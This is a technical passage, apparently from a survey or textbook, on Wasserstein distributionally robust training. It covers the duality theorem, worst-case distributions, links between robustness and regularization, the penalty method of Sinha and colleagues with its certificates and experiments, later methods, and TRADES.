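Going from $L$ to $h$ and back applies the Legendre transform twice. In $h(\gamma)$, the adversary may use any budget $b$, with a penalty of $\gamma$ per unit. It therefore maximizes the average of $\ell-\gamma d^p$ over all couplings that start from $\hat P$. Nothing links one example to another, so the adversary can choose the best destination for each example separately, and $h(\gamma)$ is the expectation in the theorem.

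The last step exchanges a supremum with an expectation, which is always valid on a finite training set. For a general $\hat P$, the exchange depends on a measurability condition, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the duality formula holds at every positive radius exactly when this condition holds at every positive value of the dual multiplier. Earlier proofs assumed more. Blanchet and Murthy allow any nominal distribution on a complete separable metric space, but require an upper semicontinuous loss and a lower semicontinuous ground cost. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* independently proves a very similar theorem by constructing distributions whose risk approaches the right side of the duality formula.

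The formula can fail when the radius is zero. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a loss that is 0 at the point 0 and 1 everywhere else, with all the data at 0. The risk is 0 with no adversary, but the worst-case risk is 1 at every positive radius. The right side of the formula is continuous in the radius, so it also gives 1 at radius zero.

### The worst distribution

Let $\gamma^*$ be the budget multiplier that attains the dual minimum. Blanchet and Murthy show that a coupling within the budget is a worst case if it moves mass only to points that maximize the loss minus $\gamma^*$ times the transport cost and, when $\gamma^*$ is positive, uses the entire budget. If $\gamma^*$ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to where the loss is highest.

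*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* proves that if a worst-case distribution exists for $n$ training examples, one such distribution splits at most one example between two destinations and moves each of the others whole or leaves it in place. Once the candidate destinations are known, choosing how much mass to send to each is a linear program with a single budget constraint, and such a program has a solution that splits at most one example.

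With the 0-1 loss, the adversary is greedy and pushes examples across the decision boundary, nearest first, until the budget runs out. Take the six examples on a line from the previous section and the natural classifier, with boundaries at 1.25, 4.5 and 7. The distances from the examples to the nearest boundary are 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.5, 1.25 and 2. For $p=1$ and a radius of 0.3, the total budget is 1.8. Pushing the four nearest examples across uses 1.5, and the remaining 0.3 is enough to move 24 percent of the mass of the example at 0. The worst-case error is $4.24/6\approx0.71$, compared with 1/3 under a pointwise budget of 0.3.

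Here $\gamma^*=0.8$, because a move of 1.25 gains one unit of loss, so the adversary moves an example if its distance to the boundary is below $1/0.8=1.25$. Blanchet and Murthy prove more generally that, unless some of the nominal mass lies exactly at the threshold, the worst-case probability of a closed set is the nominal probability of all points within transport cost $1/\gamma^*$ of it. For a fixed classifier, an average budget therefore has the same effect on the error as a larger pointwise budget, whose size depends on how many examples lie near the boundary.

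A worst-case distribution may not exist. Suppose all the data sit at 0, the loss is $\max(0,x-1)$, and $p=1$. If the adversary moves a fraction $m\le\rho$ of the mass to $\rho/m$, the risk is $\rho-m$, which approaches $\rho$ as $m$ shrinks but never reaches it. When the loss grows faster than the $p$-th power of the distance, the adversary can raise the risk without limit by moving less and less mass farther and farther. The worst-case risk is therefore finite only if $p$ is at least as large as the growth rate of the loss.

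### Linear regression

For a linear model with squared loss, Stefansson and colleagues solve the problem for every order from 2 to infinity. The model predicts $\theta^\top x$, the residuals are $r_i=y_i-\theta^\top x_i$, labels cannot move, and $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the norm on inputs. For $2\le p<\infty$ the worst risk over the ball is

$$\max_{t_i\ge0}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i|+t_i\|\theta\|_*\big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n t_i^p\le\rho^p.$$

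This is the adversarial risk of linear regression with a separate budget $t_i$ for each example. At $p=\infty$ the constraint becomes $t_i\le\rho$ for every example, and the formula reduces to ordinary adversarial training.

The proof starts from the duality theorem. The cost of a move depends only on its length, so the adversary moves each input in the direction that increases the residual fastest, and only the length $t_i$ remains to be chosen. In terms of the cost $\nu_i=t_i^p$, the loss is

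$$r_i^2+2|r_i|\,\|\theta\|_*\,\nu_i^{1/p}+\|\theta\|_*^2\,\nu_i^{2/p},$$

which is concave in $\nu_i$ when $p\ge2$. Splitting an example between a short move and a long one therefore gains nothing over a single move of the same average cost. Below 2, the last term grows faster than the cost. A fraction $m$ of the mass moved by $\rho/m^{1/p}$ adds at least $\|\theta\|_*^2\rho^2m^{1-2/p}$ to the risk, and this goes to infinity as $m$ goes to zero. So for $1\le p<2$ the worst risk is infinite for every model except $\theta=0$, at any positive radius.

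At $p=2$ the maximum has a closed form. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the best budgets are proportional to the residuals, and the worst risk is

$$\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2}+\rho\|\theta\|_*\Big)^2.$$

Minimizing this is the same as minimizing its square root, which is the root-mean-square error plus a norm of the coefficients. If the budget is measured in the max norm, $\|\theta\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients and the method is the square-root Lasso.

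In the four-example regression the root-mean-square error is 1, so with $p=2$ and a radius of 0.5 the worst risk is $(1+0.5)^2=2.25$. The first three residuals are zero, and the worst-case perturbation uses the whole budget to move the fourth input from 4 to 3. This raises the fourth residual from 2 to 3, and the average loss becomes $9/4$. The optimal dual multiplier is 3. With this multiplier, moving one of the first three inputs by $t$ adds $t^2$ to the loss and $3t^2$ to the penalty, so they stay where they are. For the fourth example, the loss minus the penalty is $(2+t)^2-3t^2$, which is highest at $t=1$, where it equals 6. The dual value is therefore $3\times0.25+6/4=2.25$, which equals the worst risk.

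Larger orders make long moves more expensive and spread the budget.

| Order | Move of each of the first three inputs | Move of the fourth input | Worst risk at radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | | | infinite |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.88 |
| Infinity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |

The fourth example gets the largest share of the perturbation budget at every finite order because it has the largest residual. If its label is a typing error, the adversary is using that share on the error.

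### Robustness as regularization

The square-root Lasso adds a penalty on the coefficients, and it is also exactly a robust method. Something similar holds approximately for other losses and models when the ball is small. Let $g_i$ be the dual norm of the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at example $i$. A short move of length $t_i$ in the worst direction raises that example's loss by about $t_ig_i$. The adversary maximizes the average of $t_ig_i$ with the average of $t_i^p$ at most $\rho^p$, and by Hölder's inequality the maximum is

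$$\rho\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

For small $\rho$ and $p>1$, the worst risk is therefore approximately the ordinary risk plus $\rho$ times a norm of the input gradients. This penalty is larger for a model whose loss changes quickly with the input. The norm is the average gradient norm at $p=\infty$ and the root-mean-square gradient norm at $p=2$, which gives more weight to examples with large gradients. The same expansion suggests an attack on neural networks that moves examples with larger gradients farther.

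The size of the neglected terms depends on how smooth the loss is. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, take the expansion from earlier work and state its error as order $\rho^2$. For $p\ge2$ this is right if the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, but the conditions they list are weaker. For example, if $p=2$, the loss is $|x|^{1.5}$ and all the data are at 0, the gradient at the data is zero, so the entire worst-case risk of $\rho^{1.5}$ is error. In the four-example regression, the first-order estimate at $p=2$ is $1+1=2$, and the omitted term is $\rho^2\|\theta\|_*^2=0.25$.

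For some losses the penalty is exact at every radius:

- If the loss is linear in the data, the worst risk at any order is the ordinary risk plus $\rho$ times the dual norm of its gradient, since the average move is at most $\rho$ and the gradient is the same everywhere.
- The absolute loss of a linear model behaves the same way when labels are fixed. The worst risk is the mean absolute residual plus $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, which is $0.5+0.5=1$ in the running example, whatever the order.
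- At $p=1$, Mehrabi and colleagues report an exact penalty for Lipschitz losses whose derivative converges at infinity. The penalty is $\rho$ times the steepest average slope between an example and any other point. For the logistic loss of a linear classifier with fixed labels, it is $\rho\|\theta\|_*$, even if the gradients at the training examples are much smaller, because the adversary can send a little mass very far.

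Fitting the slope of $\hat y=\theta x$ to the four examples by least squares now gives 1.27. With a radius of 0.5, the slope falls to 1.22 at $p=2$ and to 1.15 at $p=\infty$, so the weaker adversary shrinks the slope more. The difference comes from the penalty term proportional to $\rho$. At $p=2$ this term contains the root-mean-square error, which is lowest at the least-squares slope. At $p=\infty$ it contains the mean absolute residual, which is lowest at a slope of 1, where the model fits the first three examples exactly but not the fourth.

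Stefansson and colleagues also show that the penalty makes $\theta=0$ optimal once the radius reaches $\|X^\top y\|/(n^{1/p}\|y\|_q)$, where $X$ has the inputs as rows and $y$ is the vector of labels. For the four examples, this radius is 2.69 at $p=2$ and 3.17 at $p=\infty$. If a model has more coefficients than examples and the rows of $X$ are linearly independent, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly. When the radius is below a positive threshold, the robust solution is the perfect fit with the smallest $\|\theta\|_*$. The threshold is the same for all orders above 2, and at $p=2$ it is at least as high.

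### Ordinary risk against robust risk

A penalty that raises a model's ordinary risk on a training sample could still help on new data. To separate this effect from a real conflict between the two goals, Mehrabi and colleagues assume unlimited data, so that the ordinary risk is the true expected loss. They then look for the Pareto-optimal models, those for which no other model in the class lowers one risk without raising the other.

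For linear regression with $p=2$ and a Euclidean ground cost, the worst risk is the closed form given above, with the expected squared error in place of the average. Both risks are convex in $\theta$, so minimizing weighted sums of them traces nearly the whole Pareto curve. Every solution is either $\theta=0$ or has the form

$$\theta=(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}v,\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[xx^\top],\quad v=\mathbb E[yx],$$

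where $\kappa\ge0$ depends on the radius and the weights. These are the solutions of ridge regression, which penalizes the squared length of the coefficients. If the features are uncorrelated with unit variance and the true relationship is linear plus noise, ridge regression multiplies all the true coefficients by the same factor. The table works this case out for a true coefficient vector of length 1, a noise variance of 1 and a radius of 0.5.

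| Factor applied to the true coefficients | Ordinary risk | Worst risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.94 |
| 0.42 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The true coefficients have the lowest ordinary risk, and multiplying them by a factor of about 0.42 gives the lowest worst risk. Factors between 0.42 and 1 are Pareto-optimal. A factor of 0.7 achieves most of the gain in robustness, lowering the worst risk by 0.31 while raising ordinary risk by only 0.09. At any radius above about 0.71, the model with the lowest worst risk always predicts zero. In simulations with ten features, a larger radius lengthened the Pareto curve. As the correlation between features increased, both risks of the most robust model rose and then fell.

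The trade-off can vanish in classification. Mehrabi and colleagues consider two Gaussian classes with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, linear classifiers and the 0-1 loss, again with $p=2$. If the covariance is the identity and the ground cost is Euclidean, the classifier that weights each feature by its mean minimizes both risks at every radius. Bhagoji and colleagues found the same result for pointwise budgets. The reason is the same for both kinds of budget. The worst error of a linear classifier depends only on how far the examples lie from its boundary, and with this covariance the direction $\mu$ puts them furthest on the correct side. Under the max norm, Mehrabi and colleagues find a trade-off. They trace it by minimizing weighted sums of the two risks, which they justify by calling the 0-1 loss convex. The loss is not convex, so their curves may miss some Pareto-optimal classifiers.

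Their last experiment fits a two-layer network with fixed, random first-layer weights to a noisy quadratic function of ten inputs. Widening the network from 250 to 1,000 units lowered both risks but did not shorten the Pareto curve. They computed the worst-case risk from the first-order expansion, so this result applies only to small radii.

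## The Lagrangian penalty method and its certificates

For linear regression, the dual multiplier has a closed form, which gives the worst-case risk over a Wasserstein ball. Neural networks have no such formula, so finding the right multiplier would require solving the inner problem many times after every change to the weights. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by fixing the multiplier $\gamma$ before training instead of fixing the radius. The adversary may then move the data any distance, but $\gamma$ times the transport cost is subtracted from its objective.

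### A price in place of a budget

Let $W_c(P,\hat P_n)$ be the lowest average ground cost of turning the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ into $P$. With the squared distance as ground cost, this is the square of the 2-Wasserstein distance, so a radius of 0.5 corresponds to an average cost of 0.25. The training problem is

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_P\Big\{\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;z)]-\gamma\,W_c(P,\hat P_n)\Big\}.$$

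As in the duality proof, the supremum over distributions splits into an average of $n$ separate maxima,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;\hat z_i),\qquad \phi_\gamma(\theta;\hat z)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,\hat z)\big\},$$

and $\phi_\gamma$ is the penalized worst-case loss.

In the four-example regression with squared cost, an example with residual $r$ has the penalized loss $\sup_t\{(|r|+t)^2-\gamma t^2\}$. If $\gamma>1$, the maximum is at $t=|r|/(\gamma-1)$ and equals $r^2\gamma/(\gamma-1)$. At $\gamma=3$, the optimal multiplier from the previous section, the average penalized loss is 1.5. Adding back the average penalty of $3\times0.25=0.75$ gives the exact worst-case risk of 2.25 for an average cost budget of 0.25. If $\gamma\le1$, the loss grows at least as fast as the penalty, and the penalized loss of the fourth example is infinite.

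Fixing the penalty $\gamma$ does not fix the adversary's budget, which the modeller learns only after training. If we train the slope of $\hat y=\theta x$ on these examples with $\gamma=3$, the best slope is 1.21 and the adversary's average transport cost is 0.31 per example, compared with 0.25 against the model $\hat y=x$. To compare their method with others that need a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, Sinha and colleagues measure the adversary's average transport cost against their trained model and set $\varepsilon^2$ to that number.

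### When the inner search becomes easy

The price also determines how hard the inner maximization is. Suppose the loss is smooth in the data, with a gradient that changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance. The loss then rises above any of its tangent planes by at most $\frac\beta2\|z'-z\|^2$. A ground cost such as half the squared Euclidean distance is 1-strongly convex, meaning that it rises above its tangent planes by at least $\frac12\|z'-z\|^2$. Write $g(z)=\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,\hat z)$ for the quantity the adversary maximizes. Combining the two bounds gives

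$$g(z')\ \le\ g(z)+\langle\nabla g(z),z'-z\rangle-\frac{\gamma-\beta}{2}\|z'-z\|^2.$$

If $\gamma>\beta$, the last term is negative and $g$ is strongly concave. It then has a single maximizer and no other local maxima, and gradient ascent with a suitable step size reduces the distance to the maximizer by a constant factor at every step. The loss need not be concave, because the penalty has enough curvature to make $g$ concave. With the full squared distance as ground cost, the penalty has twice the curvature, so $\gamma>\beta/2$ is enough.

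The regression has $\beta=2$, so the threshold on $\gamma$ for the squared cost is 1, which is also the value at which the penalized loss becomes finite. At $\gamma=3$, gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 moves the fourth input a total of 0.4 after one step, 0.64 after two and 0.78 after three. Each step removes 40 percent of the remaining distance to the optimal displacement of 1. After 15 steps, the number Sinha and colleagues use in their experiments, the remaining distance is 0.0005.

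### The training algorithm

Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw an example $z^t$ from the training data.
2. Starting at $z^t$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta^t;z)-\gamma c(z,z^t)$ until the value is within $\delta$ of the maximum. Call the resulting point $\hat z^t$.
3. Update the parameters with $\theta^{t+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_\Theta\big(\theta^t-\alpha_t\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta^t;\hat z^t)\big)$, where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and the projection returns the parameters to the allowed set $\Theta$ if the step has left it.

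The penalty does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not appear in the third line. When $\gamma>\beta$, the maximizer is unique, so the gradient at the exact maximizer is the exact gradient of $\phi_\gamma$. In practice, the method differs from PGD training in the second line, where the search does not project onto a ball and moves examples further when the loss is steep than when it is flat.

For losses that are not convex in $\theta$, Sinha and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps with a suitable constant step size

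$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8\,\Delta\,\beta_F}{T}}+\frac{2\beta_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-\beta}\,\delta.$$

Here $F$ is the penalized risk under the true distribution, $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of its stochastic gradients, $\Delta$ bounds how far $F$ starts above its minimum, and $\beta_{\theta z}$ limits how fast the gradient in $\theta$ changes with the data. The smoothness constant $\beta_F$ of the penalized risk contains a term divided by $\gamma-\beta$. The first term on the right shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a smooth nonconvex loss. The second comes from stopping the inner search early and does not shrink as $T$ grows. Both terms grow without limit as $\gamma$ falls towards $\beta$. The theorem guarantees a point with a small gradient, which may not be the best model.

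### The certificate

The duality formula turns the training objective into an upper bound on the worst-case risk. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution of the data. If the loss never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, then with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$ the following holds for every $\theta$, every average cost budget $b$ and every price $\gamma$ at once:

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le b}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \gamma b+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;\hat z_i)+\epsilon_n(t).$$

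The ball on the left is centred on the true distribution, so this is a claim about new data. The proof first applies duality to $P_0$, which bounds the worst-case risk by $\gamma b$ plus the true mean of $\phi_\gamma$. It then replaces the true mean with the sample mean. Standard learning theory bounds the error from this replacement because $\phi_\gamma$ always lies between the current loss and the largest possible loss.

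The statistical error term is

$$\epsilon_n(t)=\gamma k_1\sqrt{\frac Mn}\int_0^1\sqrt{\log N(\mathcal F,Mu)}\,du+k_2M\sqrt{\frac tn}.$$

The covering number $N(\mathcal F,Mu)$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every loss function in the model family $\mathcal F$ to within $Mu$ at every input. The numerical constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ are unspecified. For a family with $d$ parameters, the error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ under a Lipschitz condition. With a million parameters and 60,000 examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 4 before constants, far above the average loss of a well-trained classifier. Sinha and colleagues concede that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

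Their test-set version drops the statistical term by asking a narrower question. For $m$ test examples $z_i$ with empirical distribution $\hat P_{\text{test}}$,

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sup_{c(z,z_i)\le b}\ell(\theta;z)\ \le\ \sup_{P:\,W_c(P,\hat P_{\text{test}})\le b}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;z)]\ \le\ \gamma b+\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

This holds with certainty, but only for perturbations of those test examples. The leftmost quantity is the adversarial risk with a separate budget for each example. If the four regression examples were the test set, the three quantities at $b=0.25$ and $\gamma=3$ would be 1.75, 2.25 and 2.25.

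Both versions certify an average loss under every distribution in the ball, but they don't guarantee the prediction on any particular input. In the regression, a certified average of 2.25 allows a loss of 9 on the fourth example. For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, a wrong prediction gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. A certified average of 0.069 therefore limits the error rate to 10 percent under every distribution in the ball, but it doesn't identify the misclassified inputs. To bound the loss on one image, a user can apply the test-set inequality to that image alone, but must assume a label for it.

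For a fixed price the certificate is one of the straight lines from the duality proof. It touches the curve of worst risks at the budget the adversary actually spends when it faces the price $\gamma$. At that budget, the moved examples form a distribution inside the ball, and its risk equals the value on the line. For the model $\hat y=x$ the exact curve is $(1+\sqrt b)^2$, which we can compare with the certificate at $\gamma=3$:

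| Average cost budget | Exact worst risk | Certificate at price 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 1.21 | 1.53 |
| 0.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 13.5 |

A different penalty $\gamma$ gives a better bound at other budgets. At $b=1$, $\gamma=2$ gives the exact value of 4. For a neural network, a larger budget calls for a lower $\gamma$, which may make the inner search no longer concave. This affects the certificate as well as training, because if gradient ascent stops at a local maximum, the computed $\phi_\gamma$ is too small and the "upper bound" can lie below the true worst-case risk.

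Sinha and colleagues also prove that the average amount by which the adversary perturbs the training examples is close to the average over the whole population, with a gap of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ for $d$ parameters and $n$ examples. So if a model's losses are hard to raise by perturbing the training examples, they are similarly hard to raise on new data, once $n$ is large enough relative to $d$.

### The 2017 experiments

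The first experiment tested whether smoothness matters. Sinha and colleagues drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, labelled them by whether they lay inside or outside a circle, and removed the points near the circle. They trained a network with hidden layers of four and two units, once with ReLU activations and once with exponential linear units (ELUs), which smooth out the ReLU's corner. About 70 percent of the data lay inside the circle, so a robust classifier should push its boundary outwards. The penalty method pushed the boundary further out than ordinary training or training with the fast gradient method. Its boundary was nearly symmetric around the centre with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs. At $\gamma=2$ the inner problem was strongly concave over the training data for the ELU network, while the ReLU network had no such guarantee. These results agree with the theory, though they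 are only plots of one toy problem.

On MNIST they trained a small convolutional network with ELUs and set $\gamma$ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. They compared the penalty method with ordinary training and three adversarial methods: the fast gradient method, its iterated variant and PGD training. Every method had at least 99 percent accuracy on clean test images. Under PGD attacks in the Euclidean and max norms, the penalty method made the fewest errors over the range of small budgets they plotted. The inner problem was strongly concave for 98 percent of the training data, so the guarantee did not strictly cover the rest. The plotted certificate stayed above an estimate of the worst-case test loss, but it omits the statistical error term, so it is not a complete certificate for the population.

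Training with the penalty method took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods. Its advantage over those methods shrank as the adversarial budget grew. When the penalty parameter was halved, the inner problem stopped being strongly concave for over 10 percent of the data, and the differences between the methods became smaller. Compared with methods trained against max-norm attacks, again with a large adversarial budget in training, the penalty method did better on clean images and against imperceptible attacks but worse against large ones.

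The last experiment applied the same idea to control. An agent must balance a pole on a cart for up to 400 steps. During training, an adversary shifts the next state towards one with a lower reward, with a penalty of $\gamma$ times the squared distance of the shift. The agent never trains on altered physics, but the test changes the pole's mass or length by a factor of two, or gravity by a factor of five.

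| Environment | Ordinary agent, steps balanced | Robust agent, steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavier pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Shorter pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Stronger gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents balanced the pole for all 400 steps in the three easier variants. The gains in the harder variants are large, but the only comparison is with an agent that had no protection.

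### Objections and replies

The guarantee excludes the most common kind of network, because ReLU activations are not smooth. Sinha and colleagues answer that ELUs or sigmoids are easy substitutes, and that smooth networks are preferable when one wants a guarantee because worst perturbations are hard to find for ReLU networks. The max-norm is a harder problem to fix. A squared max-norm penalty depends only on the coordinate that has changed most, so it adds no curvature in most directions and the concavity argument fails. For this case they give a heuristic that alternates gradient steps with a proximal step, which shrinks the largest changes and requires only sorting the coordinates. The heuristic has no convergence guarantee, and its results followed the same pattern as those of the Euclidean version.

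A more damaging objection is that a price high enough to make the search easy also makes the adversary weak. With half the squared distance as ground cost, the gradient of the loss at the worst point $z^*$ equals $\gamma(z^*-\hat z)$, and smoothness then gives

$$\|z^*-\hat z\|\ \le\ \frac{\|\nabla_z\ell(\theta;\hat z)\|}{\gamma-\beta}.$$

If $\gamma$ exceeds $\beta$ by 10,000 and the gradient has length 10, no input moves by more than 0.001. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* starts from this observation and argues that $\beta$ is so large for realistic networks that any $\gamma$ above the threshold pulls the adversarial points back to the training data, making the penalized risk almost equal to the ordinary risk. The regression avoids this problem because its curvature is the same everywhere and any budget corresponds to some $\gamma$ above 1. For a network, $\gamma$ must exceed the curvature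 at the most sharply curved point, which may be far greater than the curvature around a typical image.

The MNIST experiment partly addresses this objection. A penalty of 0.37 was enough for nearly all the training data, so the curvature there was much lower than a worst-case bound would suggest. This evidence covers only small perturbations, and Sinha and colleagues say that against large budgets their method becomes "another heuristic".

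The constants are also unknown for large networks. Computing even the first-order Lipschitz constant of a network exactly is NP-hard, and *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* cites upper bounds of order $10^6$ for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The smoothness constant concerns second derivatives and is generally even harder to bound. Sinha and colleagues propose checking the second derivatives of the loss at each training point instead. This check takes little computation and provides some evidence, but it does not cover the other points that the search visits or rule out a higher maximum elsewhere.

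### Later penalized methods

Later methods mostly keep the penalized objective and lower the penalty coefficient below the threshold. This allows larger perturbations, but the certificate no longer holds because the search may miss the true maximum. The methods differ in how they search for it.

Sinkhorn DRO adds an entropy term to the transport cost. The worst-case distribution then spreads over many points near each example, with more probability where the penalized loss is higher. The method trains on random draws from this distribution. A 2025 method based on Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao gradient flows instead approximates the same distribution by moving interacting particles around each example.

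Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, train a second neural network as the adversary. During the min-max steps, this network learns to reproduce the moves that the search makes on the training samples. It defines a continuous worst-case distribution instead of a finite list of altered examples. They intend the method partly for stress-testing systems such as power grids and medical predictors, and tested it on synthetic and image data.

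*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* adds the condition that an optimal adversary's moves must be cyclically monotone, meaning that reassigning destinations among the examples in a batch cannot reduce the total squared distance. A reassignment leaves the altered dataset unchanged, so the loss stays the same. If it reduced the distance, it would lower the penalty, and the original moves would not be optimal. The Monge gap is the average squared distance per example that the best reassignment would save. The adversary falls short of its optimum by at least the penalty coefficient times this gap.

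Separate gradient searches can easily violate the condition. The paper gives an example in the plane whose loss has two peaks, one of height 200 at $(6,2)$ and one of height 500 at $(-6,-2)$. With a penalty coefficient of 3, the search from $(-1,1)$ climbs towards the lower peak and the search from $(1,-1)$ climbs towards the higher one. The average penalized loss is about 259. Swapping the destinations raises it to 272, and sending both examples to the second search's destination raises it to 403. The problem does not arise in one dimension, because searches with small enough steps never change the order of the points.

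The paper proposes two remedies. The first, multi-start particle ascent, runs the searches for a batch in parallel and, between rounds, switches each example to whichever point in the batch gives it the highest penalized loss. The second trains a neural adversary whose moves are the gradient of a convex function, which makes them cyclically monotone. The function is an input-convex neural network, whose architecture guarantees convexity in the input.

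The main test used CIFAR-10 with Euclidean attacks of radius 0.5. AutoAttack is a standard suite of diverse attacks, CIFAR-10.1 is a separately collected test set with the same classes, and the corrupted images have noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. All figures except the times are accuracies in percent.

| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | Corrupted | Training time |
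|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.1 | 14.8 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 81.9 | not reported |
| PGD training | 90.1 | 53.4 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 79.9 | 659 s |
| Penalty with separate searches | 90.1 | 52.4 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 79.2 | 1,320 s |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.0 | 53.1 | 49.6 | 80.2 | 79.4 | 6,241 s |
| Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao | 91.0 | 53.3 | 50.4 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 6,396 s |
| Unconstrained neural adversary | 89.5 | 50.3 | 44.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 11,051 s |
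| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.4 | 55.3 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 83.2 | 3,612 s |
| Convex-function adversary | 91.4 | 58.1 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 82.8 | 4,037 s |

The third row extends the 2017 method to penalty weights below the threshold. It did slightly worse than PGD training and took twice as long, so replacing the ball with a penalty brought no gain by itself. The unconstrained neural adversary resembles that of Cheng and colleagues, but it trains directly on the penalized loss instead of imitating a search. The convex-function adversary gained 7.4 points over PGD training under AutoAttack but took about six times as long to train. Its accuracy was only 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, compared with 3.5 points for separate searches, so its robustness is less likely to come from gradients that mislead the attack.

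The wasted-transport explanation only partly fits these results. The two new methods have the smallest Monge gaps and the highest robust accuracy, but the Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao method has the largest gap and still beats separate searches. Robustness to the chosen attack did not carry over to every distribution shift. The undefended network had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, 4.6 points above the best robust model, and only the two new methods beat it on corrupted images.

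In a cart-pole test with episodes of up to 1,000 steps, the adversary changed the pole's mass and length directly. Training against the convex-function adversary produced the longest episodes in every variant, with the largest gains for the heavy pole, the short pole and strong gravity, all outside the training range. Multi-start particle ascent came second. With a large enough random batch, that method is guaranteed to come close to the true worst case with high probability, whatever the penalty. The required batch size grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is two for the control task and 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

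## PGD training, TRADES and related losses as Wasserstein-robust objectives

The penalty methods of the previous section subtract a price for every move the adversary makes. In PGD training, the adversary pays nothing for a move of at most $\varepsilon$ and cannot make a longer one. We can write this rule as a ground cost as well:

$$\tilde c(x',x)=\begin{cases}0&\text{if }\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon,\\ \infty&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

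with the usual infinite cost for changing a label. For every $\gamma>0$ the penalized worst-case loss is then

$$\sup_{x'}\big\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\,\tilde c(x',x)\big\}=\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y).$$

Points inside the ball incur no penalty and points outside it have value $-\infty$, so the maximum is the largest loss inside the ball and does not depend on $\gamma$. Averaging this maximum over the training set gives the adversarial training objective. In the four-example regression with a budget of 0.5, the objective is 1.75 at both $\gamma=0.01$ and $\gamma=100$.

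Under this cost function, the expected cost of a coupling is 0 if it moves no mass further than $\varepsilon$ and infinite otherwise. A ball of any finite radius is therefore the infinity-Wasserstein ball of radius $\varepsilon$, and the duality formula gives a second proof of the equivalence theorem.

### Losses that depend on both inputs

Several popular variants of adversarial training compare the model's output at the perturbed input with its output at the clean one. TRADES, a method from 2019, minimizes

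$$\mathbb E\Big[\mathrm{CE}(h_\theta(x),y)+\beta\sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(h_\theta(x'),h_\theta(x)\big)\Big],$$

as Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) write it in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*. Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the vector of predicted class probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy loss, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off. The label appears only in the clean term.

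No DRO problem over distributions of $(x',y)$ alone can reproduce the TRADES objective. Take two examples with the same label at inputs 0 and 1, and a budget of 1. If the adversary swaps them, the dataset is unchanged, and so is the risk of every model. But the TRADES penalty compares each example's predictions before and after the swap, so it is nonzero whenever $h_\theta(0)$ and $h_\theta(1)$ differ. The penalty depends on which clean input each perturbed input came from, so the worst case must be taken over couplings of the clean and perturbed data.

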